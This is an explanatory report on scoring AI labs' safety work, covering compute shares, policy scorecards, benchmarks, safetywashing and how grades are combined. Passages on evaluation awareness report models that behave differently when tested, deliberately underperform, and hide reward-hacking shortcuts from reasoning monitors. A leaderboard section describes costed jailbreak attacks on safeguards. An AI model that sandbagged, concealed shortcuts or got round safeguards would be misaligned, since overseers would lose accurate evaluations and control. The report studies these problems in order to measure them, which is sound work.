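Most of this rests on anonymous sources, and OpenAI disputes the premise. In a 2024 letter to US senators, the company said it had always meant the 20% to cover safety work across the company and was still honouring the pledge. In the original announcement, OpenAI had introduced the team and promised compute to "this effort" in the same sentence, so most people took the pledge to be for the team. On OpenAI's wider reading, work that other teams would have done anyway could count towards it. The announcement gave no figure for the compute OpenAI had secured, so outsiders could not check either version.

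One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never made clear whether it had promised safety 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 each year for four years, or 5% a year for four years. Suppose that this compute could do 100 units of work a year, and that the company's total use then doubled annually, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, for a total of 1,500. Under the more generous reading, safety would get 20 units a year, or 80 in all, which is 5.3% of the total. Under the other, it would get 20 units in all, or 1.3%. The growth rate is made up, but at any fast-growing lab, a fixed share of today's compute will be a much smaller share of what the lab has later.

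### How a share can move while risk stays the same

Suppose a lab spends $100 million of its $1 billion research budget on safety, a share of 10%. It also spends money on tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Tuning teaches a model to follow instructions and to refuse some dangerous requests, so a manager could defend calling part of it safety work. If the lab reclassifies $50 million of ordinary tuning as safety work, its share rises to 15%, even though nobody has changed jobs and the models are no safer.

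A rating body would find it hard to object, because much of the work is ambiguous. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and expects companies to know far more than any regulator about which is which. Gan also considers this distinction harder to check than how much compute a lab uses.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, define the work that makes models more capable, rather than safety work. They want a definition that companies can't escape by redescribing their activities, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work. A rating body could apply the same approach by counting only work with a narrow safety purpose as safety work, which would exclude the $50 million of tuning. But the lab would then get no credit for useful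 work that serves both safety and capability, such as training a model to admit when it doesn't know something.

A lab's share depends as much on its total research budget as on its safety spending. If, without relabeling anything, the lab raises safety spending from $100 million to $150 million while its research budget doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, its share falls from 10% to 7.5%, and it drops behind a rival that changed nothing. If it instead keeps safety spending at $100 million and reclassifies $200 million of other research as product development, its share rises to 12.5% because the total falls to $800 million.

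Whether the drop to 7.5% is misleading depends on whether each advance in capability brings new dangers that need their own research. If it does, a lab whose safety budget grows more slowly than its total budget is falling behind, and the lower share correctly reflects that. Gan's model roughly fits this view, since it assumes that how much a lab learns about safety depends on the share of compute it commits, whatever the amount. But a good method of detecting deception might work on large models as well as on small ones. In that case the extra $50 million paid for useful safety research, which the lower share hides. A rating body that grades on the share is adopting the first view, perhaps unintentionally, and could at least publish the dollar amounts too.

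Efficiency causes a similar problem. The share of a lab's compute that goes to safety falls if engineers find a way to run the same safety tests on half the compute, and it rises if a safety team runs its experiments on a bigger model than it needs.

Outsiders who try to calculate a lab's safety share often don't know the lab's total. If a rating body believed that a lab had used 200 units of compute when it had used 100, it would report 10 units of safety work as 5% instead of 10%. To correct the mistake, the lab would have to disclose its total, which it may prefer to keep secret. If the rating body underestimated the total instead, the share would look too high, and the lab would have no reason to speak up.

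Counting staff or publications has the same problems. A lab can retitle an engineer as easily as it can relabel a budget line. Headcounts also mean less as AI takes over more of the work. According to IT之家, Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If 20 of a lab's 200 researchers work on safety, safety's share of staff is 10%, even if the other 180 each direct a hundred AI agents and the 20 direct none.

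A lab can look more committed to safety by becoming more secretive if a scorecard measures the share of its publications that are about safety. A lab that publishes 40 safety papers and 160 others in a year has a safety share of 20%. If it withholds 80 of the others to protect its commercial secrets, the share rises to 33%, even though the lab is doing the same research.

### When counted work displaces the rest

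Relabeling makes a measure less accurate but doesn't change the work a lab does. A grade does more harm if it leads the lab to neglect something useful. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991).

An employer wants a worker to do two jobs but can measure only one well. If both draw on the same time and attention, a bigger reward for the measured job leads the worker to neglect the other. Holmström and Milgrom discuss teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who might then spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure. A flat wage may work better than a strong reward for the measured job. This assumes that the worker will do a reasonable amount of both jobs for a flat wage, and that effort spent on one leaves less for the other. If doing one job makes the other easier, rewarding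 the first can help both.

For a lab scorecard, the rating body takes the employer's place and the grade takes the place of pay. Suppose that a lab has 100 units of effort to spend on reducing risk. It divides them between counted work, such as published safety research, and uncounted work, such as protecting its models from theft. Suppose also that

risk reduction = √(counted work × uncounted work).

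If the lab's whole budget is 1,000 units, three ways of dividing the effort give these results:

| Counted work | Uncounted work | Safety share | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5% | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 8% | 40 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.5% | About 22 |

As the lab shifts effort towards what the rating body counts, its safety share nearly doubles, but its risk reduction falls by more than half.

The square root is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Nobody has estimated the real relationship for a lab. The formula gives the two kinds of work equal weight and makes each worthless without the other. That is plausible for some pairs, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests achieves little if a thief can copy the model and remove the training. But if the two kinds of work added up, every split would be equally good, and if counted work mattered much more, a shift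 towards it would help. With exponents of 0.8 for counted work and 0.2 for uncounted work, instead of one half for each, the 80/20 split yields about 61 and the even split still yields 50.

A grade might also persuade a lab to increase its total effort, as rating bodies hope. Under the square-root formula, if the lab adds 50 units of counted work and leaves its 50 units of uncounted work alone, risk reduction rises from 50 to about 71. But if it also moves 30 units from uncounted to counted work, it has 130 counted units and 20 uncounted, and risk reduction is only about 51. Its total effort has risen by half and its safety share has risen from 5% to 13%, but it is hardly any safer. A rating body that sees only the counted work can't tell how much of the increase is new safety work and how much was moved from uncounted work.

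### How a safety share differs from an overhead ratio

A lab's safety share is more like a charity's program ratio than its overhead ratio, because charities try to keep the program ratio high and a rating body would reward labs for a high safety share. Some charities cut their finance staff because donors reward low overhead, but a lab has no reason to cut the work that counts toward its score. It could instead raise its share by calling model tuning safety work, much as a charity can raise its program ratio by charging a manager's pay to programs.

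Labs also differ from charities in the work that the score leaves out. A charity that wants a high program ratio spends less on administration, which few donors want to fund. At a lab, most work outside the safety share is capability research and serving customers. Both bring in revenue or are expected to, so a lab is unlikely to underfund them to improve its grade.

Work that protects the public is more vulnerable if it doesn't count as safety and earns little money. This could include security, incident response and the systems that monitor AI agents if a rating body counted only safety research. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. A lab with a similar system could report a higher safety share by employing fewer reviewers and spending the savings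 on safety research papers.

This is an inference from the multitask model and from what happened at charities. No rating body has graded labs on a safety share, so there is no case of a lab cutting such work to raise that share. The risk probably varies with the type of work. Labs have a commercial reason to stop competitors from stealing their models, which gives security some protection that incident response may lack.

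A rating body could respond by counting security and monitoring as safety. That would remove the reason to neglect them, but it would also widen the definition and give labs more to relabel. For example, a company needs to secure its payroll system whether or not its models are dangerous, and under a loose definition that work would count as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has a more useful proposal, which is that companies log all their compute by type of workload, with monitoring separate from research and from serving customers, and publish a summary. Readers could then see if monitoring shrank while safety research grew.

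Charities also depend on money from people who dislike overhead. A lab gets its money from customers and investors, and there is no evidence that either would pay more for a higher safety share. Publishing the share would therefore put less pressure on labs than overhead ratings put on charities, so labs would be less tempted to manipulate the figure but would also have less incentive to improve. A legal minimum, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes, would be more like the caps on indirect costs that funders write into charities' grants.

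American charities report overhead on a tax form with set categories, though some fill it in loosely. Labs have no agreed categories for safety spending, so two labs doing identical work could honestly report shares of 6% and 15%.

### The case for a floor

One advantage of shares is that a large safety share is hard to fake entirely, whereas a lab can write an impressive policy in a few weeks. The lab with a $1 billion budget and $100 million of real safety work would have to relabel another $233 million to reach Bengio and colleagues' one third. Hundreds of employees might know the label was false, and any of them could say so. The $50 million of tuning is much easier to relabel.

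The share of compute that goes to safety is also evidence of a lab's priorities, because a chip used for safety work can't be used for something else at the same time. OpenAI didn't have to give anything up when it promised compute to its Superalignment team. It had to choose between the team's work and other uses each time the team asked for chips, so the reported refusals are better evidence of its priorities than the pledge.

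In Gan's model, a lab can free up compute for extra safety research by serving its customers less or by doing less capability research, and its safety share rises by the same amount either way. Only the second delays new capabilities, which leaves more time to learn about safety but also keeps the lab longer at each dangerous stage. The full breakdown that Dean and Larsen propose would show which one the lab cut, which is another reason to prefer it. In their sample disclosures, capability research takes 66% of compute at a company developing at full speed and 20% at one that has slowed down, a difference that a safety share alone could miss.

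None of this makes a share precise enough for ranking labs. When one debatable decision about tuning can add five percentage points, a lab at 12% isn't meaningfully ahead of one at 10%. A minimum share would identify a lab that reaches only 1% under any reasonable definition, without treating small differences among the other labs as important. A lab well above the minimum would gain nothing by relabeling more of its budget as safety, though labs just below it would still be tempted to.

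The AI Futures Project proposes a floor that would start at about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on making their models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for it alone and share the benefits with its competitors. If the arrangement produced real safety work, the government could raise the floor, for example to 25%.

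The project acknowledges that publication could make safety research less relevant to the models that matter most, because companies may keep their best code and newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. It also regards compute shares as imperfect proxies for risk. A lab that catches a model trying to shape its successor to its own ends needs to withdraw the model until it has a remedy, but withdrawing it earns no extra credit if the lab already meets a 25% floor.

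## Choosing measures: published policies and safety test scores

Today's rating bodies rely mainly on published policies and tests of models, rather than on safety shares. A policy may not describe what the lab actually does. Test scores are based on a model's actual behaviour, but only in the situations tested.

### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

Each of SaferAI's 65 criteria has a checklist. One criterion concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. To meet it, a framework has to state a tolerance for each kind of risk, such as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A description of the worst acceptable scenario also counts.

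A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Increasingly thorough treatment scores 75%, 90% or 100%. SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important.

Two researchers at SaferAI did the initial scoring of 12 companies on 65 criteria, and two others checked it for consistency. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so a company that disputes its score can point to the sentence it thinks the scorers misread. The grades from the AI Safety Index's reviewers are confidential, so a company can't challenge them this way.

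No company reached 50% in any of the four groups of criteria. Governance had the widest gap between typical and best practice. The median company scored 20%, while one that copied the best provision for each criterion from its competitors would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and most scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified.

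SaferAI had helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can check the reasoning behind G42's scores, but a rating body that grades a document it helped write still has an interest in the result. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

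### What a policy leaves out

SaferAI scores whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company can score well for setting a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must act, even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model could be released without reaching it. It can also score well for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems.

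Readers also can't learn from the score whether a company keeps its commitments. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing such results. A draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests, but the final version left them out.

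Scoring published policies can also underrate a lab that has careful internal practices but a short, vague framework. SaferAI accepts this because it thinks labs should put these practices in writing. In its first ratings, in 2024, it also gave credit for research papers and system cards, but that favoured companies that publish a lot and left scorers guessing whether a company still did what an old paper described.

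SaferAI's scorecard gives a firm promise more credit than a vague one, but California's SB 53 may push labs the other way. Under that law, a developer can be fined for violating its own framework, and a vague promise is harder to violate. A lab's lawyers might therefore advise it to make vaguer promises and accept a lower grade. A firm promise is better evidence than it was before the law, because a lab that makes one risks a fine. The size of that risk is uncertain because it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

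### Scoring labs on their White House promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

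OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). The average was 53%. Yes-or-no scoring leaves less to the scorer's judgement than SaferAI's scale does, but it gives the same point for a thorough effort and a barely adequate one. This is partly why OpenAI could score 83% here and 33% with SaferAI, which also sets a much higher standard.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. These scores could be a poor measure of security. A company may get zero because it protects its weights poorly, or because it protects them well and keeps the details from potential thieves. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so some of the 11, such as Palantir and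 Salesforce, may have had few weights of their own to protect.

Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, so that each company controlled its own score through what it published. This is also the study's main weakness as a check on conduct, because a company could gain a point by publishing a page about work it had done for years, but not by improving its security without announcing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them.

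The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. A company that already paid outsiders to find flaws in its software got credit for keeping its promise to do so. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet it, and especially on what they would not have done otherwise.

### Policies and signatures in the AI Safety Index

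The AI Safety Index draws on journalism and court cases as well as companies' own documents, so its reviewers can compare policy with conduct. The comparison is clearest for whistleblowing. Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies, and Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed parts of theirs or of related systems. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised features like anonymous reporting channels and coverage of safety framework violations. But even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company would investigate a report and check that the system works.

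The reviewers cited Meta's non-disparagement agreement, complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, and an alleged firing at OpenAI as conduct that didn't match the policies. An employee deciding whether to report a danger would probably care more about these cases than about how the policies are worded.

Conduct is harder to compare fairly, though, because outsiders learn more about it at some companies than at others. Reviewers found no reported whistleblowing incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some thought this left them with little to evaluate, while others noted that it meant no reported retaliation. A company might have a clean record because it treats employees well, because nobody dared to complain, or because no reporter was paying attention. A rating body that counts known scandals may punish the companies that journalists watch most closely.

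A signed commitment is even weaker evidence than a published policy. Four companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, have no published safety framework. Reviewers gave them some credit in the safety frameworks domain for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but neither had done so by June 2026. Any credit they received for signing that commitment rewarded a promise they had not kept.

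The credit was small, and Mistral and DeepSeek still got an F for the domain. But five of the ten indicators for information sharing also measure voluntary cooperation. Three concern the Seoul commitments, the EU's code of practice and a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The other two concern a company's reporting to the G7 and its answers to the institute's survey, both of which take more work than a signature and give outsiders something to check.

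### What a safety benchmark measures

A simple safety benchmark might contain 1,000 harmful requests. Testers send them all to a model, and people or another AI model decide which answers are refusals. If the model refuses 970, it scores 97%. Other benchmarks test whether a model shows bias, leaks private information or lies under pressure.

Benchmarks have two advantages over policies for a rating body. The rating body can run the same questions on every publicly available model without asking the labs for anything, and a lab can't raise its score by rewriting a document. But a lab can train a model on the benchmark's questions or close imitations, which will raise the score more than it improves the model's behaviour elsewhere.

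Four of the nine indicators in the AI Safety Index's current harms domain are benchmarks or sets of benchmarks. Two come from Stanford, one is TrustLLM, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compiled the fourth. Anthropic and OpenAI scored best, and Mistral and DeepSeek scored much worse than the others. One reviewer considered passing such tests basic functionality. Several pointed out that products from companies with high scores still cause serious harm.

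### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a group led by the Center for AI Safety, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. If larger models score higher on a safety benchmark because they are larger, a lab can claim progress on safety just by training a bigger model.

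The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, to get one number for each model's general ability. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, which means models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. The researchers used each model's value on this combination as its capabilities score.

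They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to calculate how closely the two rankings agreed. It is 100% when the rankings are identical, zero when they are unrelated and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

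| Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Researchers at the time used both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment, meaning how well a model gives people what they want. MT-Bench scores a model's answers in 80 conversations, while Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses users' votes. MT-Bench was an ordinary capability test by the standard of other capability tests, and some raw models beat many tuned chat models on it.

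Ren and colleagues reported that scores on many other safety benchmarks, though not all, correlated highly with capability, and they found it hard to guess in advance which ones would. They recommended that anyone who creates a safety benchmark publish this correlation, but warned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measures nothing useful could also have one.

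Part of the correlation may come from the choice of models, which ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to some of the largest open models of the time. Across that range, larger models will score higher on almost any test that requires understanding the question. The correlation could be much weaker among the models that a lab scorecard compares, the leading models of 2026, because they are closer to one another in ability.

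A safety gain can be real even when safety scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models give fewer dangerous medical answers, their users are better off, whatever the cause. A scorecard meant to help users choose a model can therefore use the raw score. One meant to reward labs for safety work should compare each model with others of similar ability. Suppose that models of a certain ability typically score 80% on a safety benchmark, and stronger models typically score 90%. A lab whose weaker model scores 85% has probably done extra safety work, while a lab whose stronger model scores 88% may have done less than its rivals. The stronger model is still safer on that test, so a rating body would need to explain whether its grade measures the model's safety or the lab's safety work.

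The Future of Life Institute used the Arena leaderboard to choose companies, not to grade their safety, so it treats Arena as a guide to capability. Safetywashing is still a concern, though. One of the index's reviewers criticised labs' own risk assessments for defining dangerous capabilities narrowly, and the institute warns that this narrow definition lets companies promote their products as safer than alternatives when the products hardly differ on the largest risks.

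### Recognising a test and hiding a shortcut

Benchmark scores are useful only if a model treats a test question as it would treat a real one. Recent models sometimes recognise a test and answer differently. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when they look like a test and 90% when they look like ordinary use. It will score 99% on a benchmark full of obvious test questions. If the lab's next model is better at recognising tests, its score may rise even though it is no safer for users.

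The problem can also affect tests of dangerous abilities, where a model that deliberately does badly would seem less dangerous than it is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes, in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A rating body could make its questions look more like real use, but the best examples of real use are customers' conversations, which the lab has.

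Testers also look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This helps only as long as the model keeps writing down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which training made a model less open. Google wanted to penalise the model for getting high scores without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes a test but doesn't work. It accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too.

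Open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's report in which signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone who counted only mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

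In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. But the run was small and wasn't part of training any model that Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites this case as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

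A scorecard could create the same pressure, though no rating body was involved in this case. If a grade depended on how rarely a lab's models mention cheating, the lab could raise its grade fastest by training the models not to mention it. The lab might do this without meaning to deceive anyone, as Google did. Rating bodies can reduce the risk by checking the models' finished work as well as their reasoning.

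A benchmark can also come too late. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### Pricing a safeguard's failure

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a measure closer to the harm that people worry about. Labs build safeguards to stop their models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past these safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A higher cost means a better-defended model.

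For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues wrote or collected 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They then combined techniques, most of them already public, into 1,500 attacks. A computer picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. To save money, the team first tried each attack on a few requests and dropped the attacks that failed on more than half. They counted an attack as reliable if it succeeded on at least 75% of all the requests in at least one domain.

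| Model | Developer | Reliable attacks among 1,000 random ones | Reliable attacks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The price depends mainly on how many attempts an attacker needs. If 63 in 1,000 random attacks work, an attacker can expect to need about 16 attempts to find one. If 18 work, it takes about 56. For the two models that withstood every attack, FAR.AI could give only a minimum price, because a test can miss rare weaknesses. If one random attack in 500 worked, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no working attack about one time in seven.

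These differences are much larger than the differences between the companies' policies. SaferAI gave OpenAI's framework 33%, Google DeepMind's 20% and xAI's 16%. Readers couldn't have inferred from those scores that one company's safeguards cost over a hundred times as much to defeat as another's. The frameworks cover more than misuse, so the two measures needn't agree, but for misuse the price of defeating the safeguards is much more informative.

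The results also don't look like a simple by-product of capability. Grok 4.5 is a later model than Grok 4.3, yet random search found more reliable attacks against it. Grok 4.5 did improve in biology, where the number of reliable attacks the expert found fell from ten to none. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of work on several layers of defence. There are too few models, though, to calculate a meaningful correlation of the kind Ren and colleagues used.

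The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost. Five experts checked 600 answers and found that the automated scorer had missed a third of the successful attacks in biology, though its errors were not large enough to change the ranking. The results also go out of date quickly, and Google has already released Gemini 4 Argon since the tests.

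A lab could try to improve its price by blocking only the techniques that FAR.AI has described. That would be less worrying than training on a benchmark's questions, because real attackers use those techniques too, and blocking them makes the model harder to misuse. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks. It would be more worrying if a lab improved its price by making the model refuse harmless questions about chemistry or computer security, so a rating body that uses the price should check that the model still answers them.

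The leaderboard doesn't include attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can be more powerful, and it doesn't measure whether the dangerous answers were accurate enough to help anyone. It covers four companies and leaves out Meta, Mistral and the Chinese labs. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so a model could have the highest price on the list and still encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm, or escape its developer's control.

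### Comparing the measures

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above and on what happened when labs reported safety shares. "Cost to fake" means how much a lab would have to spend or risk to get a better result without becoming safer.

| Measure | Cost to collect | Cost to fake | Closeness to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share | High, because it requires the lab's internal figures | Low for small changes, higher for large ones | Low |
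| Signed commitment | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Published policy | Moderate, since SaferAI read over 100 pages closely | Low, but rising where the law penalises broken promises | Low |
| Lab's account of its own practices | Moderate | Moderate, because employees may expose a lie | Low to moderate |
| Record of conduct | High, and dependent on leaks and lawsuits | High | Moderate to high, but with many gaps |
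| Safety benchmark | Low | Moderate, because a lab can train for the test | Moderate at best |
| Cost of defeating safeguards | High, at several hundred thousand prompts for four models | High | High for the misuse it covers, none for other risks |

The measures that are hardest to fake cost the most to collect, so a small rating body will be tempted to rely on policies and signed commitments. It could instead spend its money on tests for misuse, where testing works, and read policies mainly for risks that nobody can yet test well. Even then, it would find little to grade on loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks describe research the company hopes to do, not safeguards it already has.

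## Combining measures into a grade

After choosing its measures, a rating body must decide how much each one counts, whether a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another, and where to set the boundaries between grades. These decisions can change a lab's grade even when nothing at the lab has changed. They also determine which improvements the lab is rewarded for making.

### Weights

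The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission, explains how people who rank countries can combine several indicators into one index, called a composite indicator. A lab's overall grade is also a composite indicator. The handbook treats all weights as value judgements, whatever method produced them. This includes equal weights, which may just mean that nobody knew enough to choose others.

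A scorecard that weights its domains equally usually weights its individual indicators unequally, and vice versa. The AI Safety Index's six domains count equally. If reviewers also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators would count for 4.2% of the total and each of the ten information sharing indicators for 1.7%. If all 37 indicators counted equally instead, information sharing would rise from 17% of the total to 27%, and existential safety would fall to 11%.

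A rating body can also count the same thing twice, such as when signing the Seoul commitments earns a company credit under both information sharing and safety frameworks. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so with equal weights, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the total, three times as much as technical safety research. This may be justified, because a lab's whistleblowing policy and its record can differ widely. The handbook advises considering what two indicators mean, not only how closely they correlate, before reducing their weight.

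A panel can set weights openly by giving each expert a fixed number of points to divide among the indicators. According to the handbook, this works for at most 10 or 12 indicators. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could do it for the six domains, but hardly for all 37 indicators. Publishing the weights would show readers what the panel values, but it would also help labs see where they could raise their grades the most with the least effort.

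### Averages, minimums and gates

The AI Safety Index averages six domain scores, so raising any one of them by a full grade, such as from D to C, adds about 0.17 to the overall score. A lab gains as much by sharing more information as by making a better plan for controlling systems more capable than people, though sharing information is probably much easier.

Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety in the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard. A zero there would have lowered its total from 2.66 to roughly 2.4, which would still have earned it a C+ and first place. Gains in some areas can also offset declines in others. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Anthropic's grade fell from a B to a C+ for risk assessment and from an A- to a B+ for information sharing. Its total fell only from 2.67 to 2.66 because its other four grades rose.

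Charity Navigator used a formula that made such trades harder. Its overall score combined a financial score *F* and an accountability score *A*, each out of 100:

score = 100 − √(((100 − *F*)² + (100 − *A*)²) / 2)

The formula takes each score's shortfall from 100 and squares it, which makes one large shortfall count for more than two moderate ones. It then averages the squares, takes the square root and subtracts the result from 100. A charity with 100 for finance and 60 for accountability gets 71.7, where a simple average would give it 80.

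A rating body could also use a geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, or take the lowest score. The four rules give similar grades unless an organisation scores much better on some measures than on others.

| Rule | Scores of 80 and 80 | Scores of 100 and 60 | Scores of 100 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 80 | 77.5 | 44.7 |
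| Charity Navigator's former formula | 80 | 71.7 | 43.4 |
| Minimum | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The rule also affects what an organisation does next. Suppose a charity has 90 for finance and 60 for accountability. Under a simple average, ten more points on either score add five to the total. Under Charity Navigator's formula, ten more points for finance add 0.9 and ten more for accountability add 6.8, so the charity has good reason to work on accountability.

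Charity Navigator took 15 points off the accountability score for each of four failings, which included having no independent majority on the board and having no independent accountant prepare or review the accounts. A charity with one of these failings and an otherwise perfect record scored 89.4, but it needed 90 for four stars. A simple average would have given it 92.5. Under Charity Navigator's formula, no charity with one of these failings could get four stars, however good its finances were.

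A minimum rule sets the overall grade at the lowest domain grade, so strength in one domain can't offset weakness in another. Applied to the Summer 2026 domain grades, it would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Meta would get the same grade as Mistral, despite doing better in every domain except existential safety. Improving in other domains wouldn't help Meta until it raised its existential safety grade. Any error reviewers made in a company's lowest-graded domain would also carry directly into its overall grade.

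A gate is a compromise in which the rating body averages the scores as usual but caps the overall grade of any lab that misses a minimum on one measure. If a lab had needed at least a D in existential safety to get more than a D overall, Meta's Summer 2026 grade would have fallen from D+ to D, and the top three labs' grades would not have changed. If the minimum had been a C, all four would have got a D. Where to set the gate is another value judgement, and a lab just below the minimum will be keen to reach it. A rating body should therefore put gates on measures that are hard to fake, such as the cost of defeating a model's safeguards, and not on whether a lab has published a policy.

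### How charities responded to stars

Charity Navigator gave charities four stars for a score of 90 or more, three for 80 to 90, two for 70 to 80 and one for 55 to 70. Each cut-off was a notch, a point where a small change in score produces a jump in the published grade. A charity scoring 89.9 got one star fewer than a charity scoring 90.

In *Navigating the Notches*, the economist Jennifer Mayo (2025) found that charities adjusted to reach these notches and that donors rewarded them for it. The study covers about 9,000 charities a year from 2002 to 2019, and an earlier draft (Mayo, 2021) describes the method in detail.

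Mayo first counted the scores on each side of the four-star notch at 90, leaving out two years when Charity Navigator changed its method. There were 6,697 scores between 89 and 90, and 7,644 between 90 and 91. Without the stars, there would be no obvious reason for the number to jump at 90. Economists call a surplus just above a notch "bunching".

To estimate how far charities had moved, Mayo sorted the scores into bins 0.2 points wide and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each bin. The fit excluded the bins around the notch at 90, where charities might have adjusted their scores, so the curve estimated how many charities would have had each score if none had been trying to reach 90. Charities that moved above 90 must have come from below it, so Mayo widened or narrowed the excluded range until the number missing below the notch matched the surplus above. Mayo then divided the surplus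 by the height of the curve to get the average response.

By this estimate, charities near the four-star cutoff scored about two points higher than they would have without the stars. The estimates for 2015 and 2019 were above three points. Bunching at the lower cutoffs was not statistically significant. A 14% jump in the raw count seems small for an average response of two points, so the evidence that charities responded is stronger than the evidence for the size of their response.

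To convey the size of the response, Mayo also compares it to halving administrative spending. Charities did not halve this spending, but one that changed nothing else would have had to in order to gain as many points. Mayo looked directly for bunching in administrative costs around the level that earned full points, and mostly found no significant effect. The exception was 2018, when charities' administrative share was 0.6 percentage points lower than expected, compared with an average share of 10.6%.

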